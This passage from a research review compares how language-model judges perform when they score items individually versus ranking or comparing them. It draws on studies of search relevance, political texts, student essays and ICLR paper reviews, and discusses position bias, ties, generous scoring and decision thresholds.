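
A judge's comparisons could be less noisy than its scores if its standard shifts from one call to the next. It might start one explanation by stressing language errors, then mark everything in that prompt harshly. Suppose essay C is truly one point better than essay G. Each score has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each call also adds a random shift, with a standard deviation of 1, to every score in it.

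If the teacher scores the essays in separate calls, both kinds of error affect the difference between the scores. Its variance is 2 × 0.5² + 2 × 1² = 2.5, so its standard deviation is 1.58. With normally distributed errors, C ranks higher 74% of the time. If one prompt contains both essays, the shift is the same for both and cancels. The standard deviation falls to 0.71, and C ranks higher 92% of the time.

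The benefit depends on how far apart the essays are:

| True gap | Right order, separate calls | Right order, one call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 76% |
| 1 | 74% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Judging two items in the same call helps most when the pair is moderately difficult. Very close pairs are hard to order either way, but mistakes on them have little effect on the overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes the related point that, with real judges, the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking.

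The shift also cancels if the judge scores both essays in the same prompt instead of ranking them. Averaging five separate scores for each essay would also reach 92% if the errors are independent, but it would take ten calls instead of one.

Position bias can cancel the gain from judging both essays in one call. If the judge adds a point to whichever essay comes first, and each essay comes first half the time, accuracy drops from 92% to 75%, almost the same as with separate calls.

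A teacher can measure the shift by having the judge score C and G together in, say, 20 calls. The teacher then computes the variance of C's score minus G's, first with both scores from the same call and then with the scores from different calls. In the example, these variances would be 0.5 and 2.5. If they are about equal instead, the judge's standard isn't shifting between calls, and scoring C and G in the same prompt won't help in this way.

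Marks and Vollberg saw something similar to a shift. When models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the ratings from repeated runs fell along a few nearly straight lines with different slopes. The models used more of the scale in some runs than in others, but the ratings within a run stayed roughly in proportion.

### One model is one rater

When a judge scores items separately, its leniency doesn't affect their order if it is equally lenient in every call. Other distortions don't affect the order either, as long as the better item always gets the higher score.

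This suggests that ranking may help language models less than it helps people, because much of its appeal with human raters comes from differences between them. If a strict teacher marks essay A and a lenient one marks essay B, the order of the marks partly reflects how strict each teacher is. Asking each teacher for a ranking removes this problem. When one model scores every essay, there are no differences between raters, so ranking has less to correct. That would fit Licht and colleagues' finding that the advantage people get from comparing did not carry over to language models.

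The evidence for this argument is mixed. In Shah and colleagues' circle and piano tasks, comparing items worked better than scoring them, even though each pair of scores came from one person. GPT-5 was also a single rater, and when it compared answers it had given the same score, it ordered most of them correctly, although ties in the written scores explain part of that gain.

A model's scores also vary from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, two judges gave answers that had lost a comparison average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10, while the winners usually scored above 8. With gaps that small, a little variation can reverse the order. But comparing can introduce its own errors, such as the bias toward assertive or flattering answers that Tripathi and colleagues found.

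An experiment with five models and a hundred essays could directly test whether differences between raters explain most of the advantage of comparing. In one condition, each essay is scored by a single model chosen at random, as might happen with human graders. In the other, every model scores all the essays, and the investigator evaluates each model's order separately. The same models also compare the essays in pairs. If differences between raters do explain most of the advantage, comparing should clearly beat scoring in the random condition and barely beat it when one model scores everything. The test should use probability-weighted scores so that ties don't decide the result.

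### When scores beat ranks despite different scales

When raters use a scale differently, people often convert their scores to ranks. Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this can discard useful information even if nothing is known about how the raters' scales differ.

In the simplest case, two reviewers each receive one of two papers at random. Each reviewer's scale can be distorted in any way that still gives a better paper a higher score. Each reviewer has only one paper to rank, so anyone relying on ranks has to guess which paper is better and is right half the time.

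Choosing the paper with the higher score may do no better than guessing. Suppose two papers have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.3 and are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. One reviewer reports the true quality, and the other adds 1. The paper scored by the second reviewer always gets the higher score, but it is the better paper only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales.

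A rule that includes some chance can. It picks the higher-scored paper with probability

½ + ½ × g/(1 + g)

where g is the gap between the two scores. If the generous reviewer has the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule is right 80% of the time. If the generous reviewer has the worse paper, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, and the rule is right 33% of the time. On average it is right 57% of the time. The gap is wider when the generous reviewer has the better paper, so the rule favours the higher score more strongly when the higher score is correct.

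The improvement is small. In Wang and Shah's simulation, the rule was right about 55% of the time when one reviewer added a point. When both reviewers reported the true quality, the rule was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right.

However many reviewers there are, choosing the paper with the higher mean or median score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. But Wang and Shah's rule is guaranteed to if it is applied to pairs of scores and followed by a majority vote. Wang and Shah also extend the rule to full rankings, where it uses scores to order neighbouring items that the reviewers' comparisons leave undecided.

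These results assume that a rater's scores and rankings agree. Wang and Shah say that this may not hold for quick online tasks, where people spend little time on each question and often find ranking easier. Shah and colleagues' experiments used such tasks, so the two sets of findings are compatible. The conflicts between Llama's scores and comparisons suggest that the assumption can fail for language models too.

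Someone using several models as judges can usually avoid the problem of different scales by having every model score every item, then putting each model's scores on a common scale before averaging them. Having every model score every item is much cheaper than asking human reviewers to do so.

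## Which format agreed better with the reference in direct tests?

A judge that sees several items in one prompt can apply the same standard to all of them, but it may also favour items in certain positions. Only experiments can show which effect is larger, and the fairest ones test both formats on the same items against the same reference ordering.

### Search results

Godfrey and colleagues suspected that earlier search tests had underrated numeric scoring because the scorers could answer only yes or no. They tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) on ten public datasets. For each query, a keyword search supplied 100 documents, and the models saw the first 300 words of each. A model either scored every document separately or ranked the documents in lists of 20.

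The researchers joined the lists in two ways: with a sliding window, and by sorting with ten pivots instead of one. In the second method, each list held the ten pivots and ten other documents, and a document's place among the pivots showed roughly where it belonged in the overall order. Both methods covered all 100 documents, then the top 50, then the top 20. Godfrey and colleagues added the extra passes to help ranking perform as well as possible.

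The table gives GPT-4o's NDCG@10 on three of the datasets. TREC 2019 contains web passages, SciFact contains scientific papers relevant to a claim, and Touché contains arguments about disputed questions.

| Method | TREC 2019 | SciFact | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, 2 levels | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.427 |
| Scores, 3 levels | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.417 |
| Scores, 5 levels | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.400 |
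| Scores, 7 levels | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.387 |
| Scores, 11 levels | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.359 |
| List ranking, sliding window | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.373 |

Averaged over all ten datasets, GPT-4o reached 0.527 with two score levels (yes or no), 0.568 with five, 0.571 with eleven and 0.585 with list ranking. Going from two levels to eleven therefore removed about three quarters of ranking's lead, and most of that improvement came from going from two to five.

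On Touché, by contrast, the finer scale did worse than the two-level scale. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that their prompt, which asked about relevance, didn't suit a dataset built around finding good arguments. A finer scale can't help much if the model is scoring the wrong quality. List ranking also did worse than the two-level scorer on this dataset.

The other models differed in which format they favoured. The next table compares eleven-level scores with the sliding window, first averaged over the public datasets and then on two private ones:

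| Model | Public: scores | Public: lists | Tax documents: scores | Tax documents: lists | Tax passages: scores | Tax passages: lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.619 | 0.645 | 0.519 | 0.541 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.511 | 0.538 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.562 | 0.563 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.626 | 0.479 | 0.534 |

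On the public data, ranking won significantly in 9 of 40 comparisons, all on DBpedia, SciFact or News. Chance alone would produce about one such win in 40 for each list method, and would not concentrate the wins in a few datasets. So ranking seems to help on some datasets, and the dataset matters more than the model or the way of joining lists. Godfrey and colleagues don't know what those three datasets have in common.

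The other 31 combinations may still include real differences, because a real difference can fail to reach significance on a dataset with few queries. On TREC 2020, Llama's lists reached 0.754 and its scores reached 0.692. That gap was bigger than on most datasets where ranking won, but it did not count as significant.

The two private datasets contain questions and documents about US tax and accounting. Both use the same 334 queries, but experts labelled the relevance of whole documents in one and of passages in the other. Ranking did better than scoring for all three models. The difference was significant in every case except when Claude ranked whole documents with pivots, where ranking led by only 0.603 to 0.600.

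Ranking may do better on private data because models have seen the public datasets, including the answers, during training. A model that has memorised which documents are relevant will do well in either format, which makes the formats look more alike than they are. The public results would then understate ranking's advantage. But the two private datasets cover only one subject, tax research, and share their queries and documents, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

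NDCG@10 ignores the order below tenth place, so a format can lead on it and still have a lower Spearman's ρ over all 100 documents. The list methods used their extra passes on the top 50 and the top 20, which include the ten places that NDCG@10 counts. The scoring methods were also at a disadvantage because Godfrey and colleagues used the model's most likely score, which leaves many of the 100 documents tied. They note that earlier work on search got better rankings from probability-weighted scores.

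Ranking also used more tokens, because the model read many documents several times. Godfrey and colleagues estimate, rounding up, that it used about 3.4 times as many as scoring. With their settings, the sliding window uses nine lists for the 100 documents, four for the top 50 and one for the top 20. These 14 lists of 20 contain 280 documents, counting repeats, or 2.8 times as many as scoring reads. The sliding window is also slow because each list depends on the one before it, while a program can send all 100 scoring prompts at once.

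Users who want both a score and a rank for each item can ask for them together. When GPT-4o returned a score next to each rank, its sliding-window ranking did not differ significantly from ranking without scores on nine of the ten public datasets. On DBpedia it was worse by less than 0.01.

### Political texts

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, measured agreement over the whole order, using Spearman's ρ. They had three sets of texts:

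- 334 survey answers, judged by how much fear of immigration they expressed
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, judged by how negative they were
- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, judged by how much the speaker was grandstanding instead of seeking facts

Human coders had already compared pairs of these texts, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into the reference ordering. The researchers tested agreement on 100 texts from each set.

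Five open models scored each text from 1 to 9. They also compared the same pairs the human coders had compared, and a second Bradley–Terry model turned those answers into an order. To reduce position bias, the researchers presented each pair in four versions, swapping the texts and their labels, and averaged the probabilities.

Comparison gave better measurements than plain scores, which bunched on a few values. Probability-weighted scores then did better than comparison. With five worked examples in the prompt, ρ was:

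| Judge | Fear: weighted scores | Fear: comparison | Ads: weighted scores | Ads: comparison | Speeches: weighted scores | Speeches: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

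Weighted scores were better in ten of these twelve cases and equal in the other two. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, also did better with weighted scores on advertisements (0.90 against 0.84) and speeches (0.65 against 0.54). The gaps on survey answers are within the margin of error, but several of the others exceed it. The result is more striking because the reference came from human comparisons, which should favour a judge that compares.

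The smallest judges were also less accurate on individual pairs when they compared texts than when they scored them. Llama-3.1-8B matched the human coders' choices on 74% of advertisement pairs by comparing and 81% with weighted scores, and on 59% and 66% of speech pairs. But Qwen-2.5-72B matched the coders equally often in both formats, on 77% of survey-answer pairs, 81% of advertisement pairs and 67% of speech pairs. For the larger judges, some of comparison's disadvantage may therefore have come from converting the pairwise choices into an order. Each speech appeared in only about 22 pairs on average, so its rank could depend heavily on which others it was compared with. But doubling the number of pairs for the survey answers hardly changed the results. Individual human choices may also be too noisy to reveal a modest difference in accuracy between the formats.

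Weighted scores can order items well even when they barely differ. Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on its most likely score that weighting hardly changed it, and its results stayed bunched around a few values. It still reached a ρ of 0.90 on the advertisements, because ρ depends on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. A text averaging 7.98 ranks above one averaging 7.95, just as an 8 ranks above a 3.

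Scoring may also work with incomplete probabilities. GPT-4o's API returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts those tokens didn't include all nine scores. GPT-4o still reached a ρ of 0.92 when it scored the advertisements with five examples.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from errors in the reference. Licht and colleagues had four people, including two of the co-authors, compare 60 pairs of survey answers on which the reference and Qwen-2.5-72B's scores conflicted sharply. The four didn't know which answer each method had placed higher. By majority vote, they agreed with the model's scores on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and reached no clear verdict on the other 18. Experts also scored the advertisements directly, and their scores had a ρ of only 0.85 with the reference, lower than Qwen-2.5-72B's.

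Comparisons were more useful for training than for prompting. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, learned from the human comparisons to score each text individually. Trained on all the available pairs, it reached a ρ of 0.91 on both survey answers and advertisements, and 0.78 on speeches. It learned less efficiently when trained to predict scores derived from the same comparisons.

### Student essays

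Shibata and Miyamura got nearly the opposite result with the two essay collections, ASAP and TOEFL11. They compared their pairwise method with two kinds of scoring. In plain scoring, the model explained its reasoning and then wrote one score. In trait scoring, it scored several qualities of the essay separately, and a program combined them. The table gives ρ with the human marks, averaged over the eight essay questions in each collection:

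| Judge | ASAP: plain | ASAP: traits | ASAP: comparison | TOEFL11: plain | TOEFL11: traits | TOEFL11: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.488 | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.148 | 0.669 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.162 | 0.445 | 0.700 | 0.193 | 0.604 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.245 | 0.574 | 0.728 | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.536 | 0.580 | 0.705 | 0.164 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
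| GPT-4o | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.732 | 0.285 | 0.695 | 0.730 |

Comparison agreed better with the reference than both kinds of scoring in 39 of the 40 combinations of judge and question on ASAP, and in 28 of 40 on TOEFL11. Seven of the twelve exceptions on TOEFL11 came from Mistral-7B, which changed its answer on 51% of those pairs when the essays swapped places, compared with 17% for GPT-4o.

Comparison's lead depends heavily on which scoring method it is tested against. On TOEFL11, GPT-4o gained 0.410 when it switched from plain to trait scoring, and only another 0.035 from trait scoring to comparison. A test against plain scoring alone would therefore have shown a much larger lead. On ASAP, trait scoring barely helped GPT-4o, and comparison still led by 0.143.

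Ties could explain the ASAP gap for GPT-4o, but they are a less likely explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. If GPT-4o had the same underlying order in both formats and lost part of it only by giving many essays the same score, its ρ from scoring would be roughly 0.732 times the ceiling that ties impose. The ceiling would then have to be about 0.80, which could happen if 71% of the essays on a question shared one score. That is conceivable on the questions marked from 0 to 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation requires 96% of essays to share a score, so it is more likely that this small model's written scores were poor.

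Two features of the method also favoured comparison. The first is that comparison used many more model calls than plain scoring, which used one per essay. Each ASAP question had about 70 to 180 test essays, so if every question got its own 5,000 pairs, each shown in both orders, comparison used at least 55 calls per essay.

The second is that the program didn't rely on the comparisons alone. Its network, RankNet, estimated each essay's strength from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, so it could learn what the preferred essays had in common and apply that to others. RankNet beat a Bradley–Terry model that used only the comparisons, whatever the number of pairs, and did well with as few as 50. Fifty pairs can include at most 100 essays, so on most ASAP questions many essays had never been compared.

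A further experiment shows how much the embeddings contributed. Shibata and Miyamura trained RankNet on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of 90% of the ASAP essays, then had it score the other 10% with no new comparisons. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.629, against 0.630 when the judge compared the test essays directly. A fair test of the formats would train the same network on the judge's scores and compare the results. Without that test, the essay results show that the whole system orders essays better than plain scores do, but not how much of the gain comes from comparing.

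This study and Licht and colleagues' both tested Llama-3.1-8B, with opposite results. Its weighted scores beat its comparisons on all three sets of political texts, but its comparisons beat its plain scores on both sets of essays. A difference in model strength can't explain this. The subject matter, the examples, the way each study took the score from the model's output, and RankNet's access to the text may each have contributed.

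### Choosing the best answer

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) compared plain scores, lists and pairs as ways to choose the best of four answers. Its 13 judge models, each with eight billion parameters or fewer, chose correctly on average 17.3% of the time with scores, 21.0% with lists and 19.7% with pairs. These averages are below the 25% expected from random choice, which suggests that ties or unusable replies counted as errors. The smallest OLMo 2 model was right in only 1.7% of cases with pairs, which poor judgment alone is unlikely to explain.

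The averages hide large differences between models:

| Judge | Scores | Lists | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.2% | 15.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9% | 14.9% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |

Lists agreed better with the reference than scores did for seven of the 13 judges, and worse for five. With judges this weak, the best format may be whichever one most reliably gets a usable reply from a particular model.

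Scoring worked better than lists or pairs, however, when the judges had to choose among up to 16 answers written by the same model. With lists and pairs, the judges sometimes picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Answers from one model tend to be similar. These judges may have been too weak to detect the differences, or the longer lists may have given them more chances to make mistakes.

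Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, used stronger and more recent judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Two native speakers chose between paired answers to 100 questions about Romanian government documents. The judges either scored each answer from 0 to 10 or chose directly, and the researchers counted how often each method matched the human choice:

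| Judge | Faithful to the source: scores | Faithful to the source: choice | Relevant to the question: scores | Relevant to the question: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 81% | 83% | 80% |

With 100 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so only the seven-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro is even weak evidence of a difference. Creanga and Dinu don't explain how they counted equal scores. If they counted ties as errors, scoring did about as well despite that disadvantage.

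Neither format worked on a third task, which compared a passage with the same passage plus an unrelated page. Human annotators preferred the version without the extra page, but Gemini 3 Pro matched their choice 0% of the time with scores and 8% with direct choice. Tied scores could explain the 0%, but a judge that couldn't tell the passages apart would be right about half the time with direct choice. So Gemini 3 Pro must have consistently chosen the longer version, probably because it interpreted the task differently from the annotators.

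### Why the results differ

The table below lists these tests alongside three discussed earlier: GPT-5's judgments of chatbot answers, the study of ICLR papers, and the item difficulty experiment from *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. Each row shows one typical judge or an average. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and task | Judge | Scoring method | Ranking method | Measure | Scores | Ranking |
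|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues: public search data | GPT-4o | Most likely of 11 levels | Lists of 20 | NDCG@10 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Godfrey and colleagues: tax documents | GPT-4o | Most likely of 11 levels | Lists of 20 | NDCG@10 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Licht and colleagues: advertisements | Qwen-2.5-72B | Weighted, five examples | Pairs, five examples | ρ | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Licht and colleagues: speeches | Qwen-2.5-72B | Weighted, five examples | Pairs, five examples | ρ | 0.66 | 0.56 |
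| Shibata and Miyamura: ASAP essays | GPT-4o | One written score | Pairs and embeddings | ρ | 0.585 | 0.732 |
| Shibata and Miyamura: TOEFL11 essays | GPT-4o | Combined trait scores | Pairs and embeddings | ρ | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| Huang and Zhou: ICLR papers | Language model | One written score | Pairs | ρ | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Item difficulty | ChatGPT-3.5 | Direct rating | Pairs | ρ | 0.183 | 0.404 |
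| Landesberg: chatbot answers | GPT-5 | One written score | Pairs | Pair accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Wang, Brahman and colleagues: best of four | 13 small models | One written score | Lists | Correct choices | 17.3% | 21.0% |
| Creanga and Dinu: relevance of Romanian answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One written score | Pairs | Agreement | 83% | 90% |

The results varied most clearly with how the researchers read the score. Ranking had its biggest wins against a single written number, and it lost or drew when Licht and colleagues used the probabilities instead. This fits Wang, Zhang and Choi's finding that weighted averages recover differences that written scores hide. Written scores still did about as well as comparison on the ICLR papers, and Godfrey and colleagues' scorers came close to list ranking when they used eleven well-described levels.

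Scorers also benefit from a point of reference, which a ranking judge gets from the other items. Five examples raised the ρ of Qwen-2.5-7B's weighted scores for fear of immigration from 0.63 to 0.81. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar benefit from putting a reference answer in the prompt. With the reference, scores from 1 to 5 identified the answer people preferred 73.6% of the time, up from 67.8%, on average across eleven open models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the increase was only from 80.0% to 81.7%, so stronger judges seem to need less help understanding the scale. Examples also help judges that compare items, so a fair test has to include them in both formats, as Licht and colleagues did.

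The similarity of the items also matters. GPT-5 often gave the same score to several answers to one prompt, and direct comparison separated most of them correctly. Political advertisements vary much more in how negative they are, so comparison has less to add. But similar items are hard for every method. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings of language models agreed much less with human preferences when the models were close in ability. Comparison can even make judgments worse if the items differ mainly in ways that mislead the judge, as with the attractive but wrong answers that Jeong and colleagues tested.

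The model also has to be good enough to benefit from comparing items. When Mistral-7B compared TOEFL11 essays, its answers depended so much on the order in which it saw them that its trait scores gave a better ranking. Stronger models are usually more consistent, but they are often better at scoring too, so using a stronger model doesn't clearly favour either format. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

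Finally, ranking used more computation than scoring in the main studies. In the search tests, ranking took about three times as many tokens. In Licht and colleagues' study, each survey answer appeared in about 38 pairs, with four prompts per pair, while a score took one prompt. Weighted scores still did better with far fewer calls. It is less clear whether the extra calls affected the essay study's result, because nobody tested repeated scoring with the same 55 calls per essay. More calls might not have helped scoring much, since averaging repeated scores did little for GPT-5's accuracy in Landesberg's test.

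## Can a rank show how good an item is?

Most of the tests so far measured ordering, which is whether one item ranks above another. Many decisions also depend on placement, which is where the scores fall on the scale. A teacher who has to fail weak essays needs to know whether each essay is good enough, and even a perfect ranking may not show that.

Suppose the teacher has three strong essays, K, L and M, from one class and three weak ones, P, Q and R, from another. A panel marks all six from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 3. One judge ranks each class as a separate list. Another scores the essays one at a time, using decimals:

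| Essay | Panel's mark | List position | Generous judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4.8 | 1 | 4.9 |
| L | 4.5 | 2 | 4.8 |
| M | 4.2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| P | 2.1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Q | 1.7 | 2 | 3.4 |
| R | 1.3 | 3 | 3.2 |

Both lists are in the right order, but K and P each come first in their list, although K is excellent and P fails. M comes last in K's list with twice P's mark. The scoring judge puts all six essays in the right order, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 1, but it passes the three that should fail.

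Ranking all six in one list would show that M is better than P, but not where the pass mark falls. Pairwise comparison has the same limitation. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a judge can prefer one item to another but has no way to report that both are bad. Bradley–Terry strengths don't show how good the items are either, because they fix only the differences between items. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias, therefore centres the strengths by convention.

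A judge can also get the overall level of the marks right but their order wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* gives the example of five essays with marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order matches the average and spread exactly, but has a ρ of −1.

### Generous and harsh judges

The clearest examples of generous scoring come from reviews of conference papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, human reviewers gave papers an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and a Llama and a Qwen model each gave 7.9. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) grouped papers by how well they had done with human reviewers. The human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while two models, when given only the text, averaged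 between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

Language models can also overrate search results. The four small open models that Yu and colleagues tested graded passages as more relevant than human assessors did in 45% to 67% of cases, and as less relevant in 5% to 12%.

Other judges score about as high as people do, or lower. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above human reviewers at three conferences, while GPT-5.4 scored above them in some fields and below them in others. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as people did, but gave lower scores than people to the papers chosen for talks. Five leading models from late 2025 gave physics essays an average of 52 out of 100, while human markers gave an average of 66. Subtracting a fixed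 number of points from every judge's scores would therefore move some judges further from the human scores.

### Five formats on the same papers

Huang and Zhou tested ordering and placement separately. Their sample of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 had 30 papers at each score level from 2 to 8 and every available paper at 1, 9 and 10. GPT-4o-mini read only the title and abstract, because giving it summaries of the full papers lowered agreement in every format. They tried five formats:

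- **Direct:** the judge scores each paper alone from 1 to 10.
- **Anchor:** the judge also sees three similar papers from the previous year with their human scores.
- **Group:** the judge scores five papers in one prompt.
- **Elo:** the judge compares random pairs. After each comparison the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected, as in chess.
- **Swiss:** the judge compares pairs over eight rounds, and later rounds match papers with similar records.

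| Format | ρ with human scores | Average score minus human average | Share of scores from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.422 | +2.13 | 97% |
| Elo | 0.410 | +0.67 | 37% |
| Group | 0.388 | +1.98 | 68% |
| Anchor | 0.369 | +2.51 | 94% |
| Swiss | 0.080 | +0.04 | 28% |

The Swiss format gave the most accurate average but could barely order the papers. Direct scoring ordered them about as well as Elo, but it gave nearly all of them scores in a narrow band, and 87 papers tied for the top score.

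Huang and Zhou then treated a score of 6 or more as "accept", for the human averages and the judge alike. By the human averages, 140 papers fell below that threshold and 92 did not. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Result | Direct | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Papers below the threshold that the judge rejected | 6 of 140 (4.3%) | 93 of 140 (66.4%) |
| Papers at or above it that the judge accepted | 92 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
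| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.034 | 0.267 |

Cohen's κ measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Direct scoring accepts nearly every paper, so it would agree with the human decisions on 40.2% of these papers by chance. It actually agreed on 42.2%, which gives a κ of (0.422 − 0.402)/0.598 = 0.034. Rejecting every paper would have agreed with 60.3% of the decisions but had a κ of zero.

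Rescaling may explain some of the large advantage that comparing papers seems to have over scoring them in these decisions. Huang and Zhou stretched the Elo ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10, but left the direct scores unchanged. The lowest-rated paper would therefore have received a 1 even if all 232 had been excellent. Stretching also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale regardless of the papers' quality, and the human average in this sample happened to be 5.16.

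### Moving the threshold

To separate the two effects, Huang and Zhou gave each format its own threshold. They ran direct scoring, Elo and Swiss on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions with human scores, then evaluated the decisions on the 8,655 that were not withdrawn. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of these below 6, so Huang and Zhou set each format's threshold to reject as close to 59.5% as possible. This raised the threshold for direct scoring, which now averaged three runs per paper, from 6 to 7.67.

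| Format | ρ | κ, threshold of 6 | κ, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, three runs averaged | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo | 0.142 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Swiss | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the papers, so the rise from 0.004 to 0.112 comes entirely from correcting threshold placement. After this correction, direct scoring led Elo by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.058) and used 3 calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

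Neither format made good decisions, though. Even with its own threshold, direct scoring was right on 57.7% of papers, less than the 59.5% that rejecting every paper would achieve. A single human reviewer, tested against the average of the others, had a κ of 0.341. Noise in the human scores can't explain most of the shortfall, because direct scoring reached 44% of the noise ceiling on the sample of 232 papers and 25% on the full set.

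All the figures are lower on the full set partly because its papers are harder to separate. Average human scores for 61% of them were between 5 and 7, close to the threshold of 6, while the sample was chosen to cover the whole scale. Elo's κ at that threshold fell from 0.267 on the sample to 0.076 on the full set, even though the share of acceptable papers was almost the same. A judge that works well on a sample with many very good and very bad papers may do much worse on the papers a conference receives.

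Huang and Zhou also compared the formats at equal cost on the sample. Elo used five calls per paper, so they scored each paper directly five times and averaged the results:

| Method | Calls per paper | ρ | κ, threshold of 6 | κ, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.396 | 0.046 | 0.288 |
| Direct, averaged | 5 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.296 |
| Elo | 5 | 0.410 | 0.267 | 0.225 |

Averaging improved the order but left κ at the threshold of 6 unchanged, because the average of generous scores is still generous. Direct scoring's lead in ρ is uncertain, because it is only half the margin of error for the earlier comparison between one direct score and Elo. Elo might also have done better if Huang and Zhou had fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons instead of updating the ratings one result at a time.

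### Did ties produce the gap in Kendall's τ?

Kendall's τ was higher for direct scoring than for Elo (0.351 against 0.285), although ρ was nearly the same for both. Ties seemed the likely reason. Huang and Zhou calculated τ with the SciPy library, which uses τ-b by default, so their values include a correction for ties.

The τ-b correction for ties is large here because direct scoring produced only five different values. Given the published average and spread, about 137 papers must have received a 7 and the top 87 an 8, so nearly half of all pairs are tied. Without the correction, direct scoring's τ would be about 0.25, below Elo's 0.285. With half credit for ties, its pair accuracy would be about 63%, against 64% for Elo. The gap in τ therefore reflects how τ-b treats ties and is not evidence that direct scoring ordered the papers better.

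### Citations, and how far the results extend

Huang and Zhou also compared scores with later citations for 126 of the papers. Among the model's scores, group scores correlated best with citations (ρ = 0.380), followed by Elo (0.308) and direct scores (0.238). Human scores had a higher correlation than all three (0.568).

A judge could match citations just by agreeing with the reviewers. After Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores, Elo fell to 0.140 and direct scoring to 0.090, neither distinguishable from zero, but the group format was still at 0.304. It was also the only format whose scores were related to citations among accepted papers. Scoring five papers together may have captured something about impact that the reviewers' scores missed. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample was 126 papers from one conference and favoured papers with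 formal publication records.

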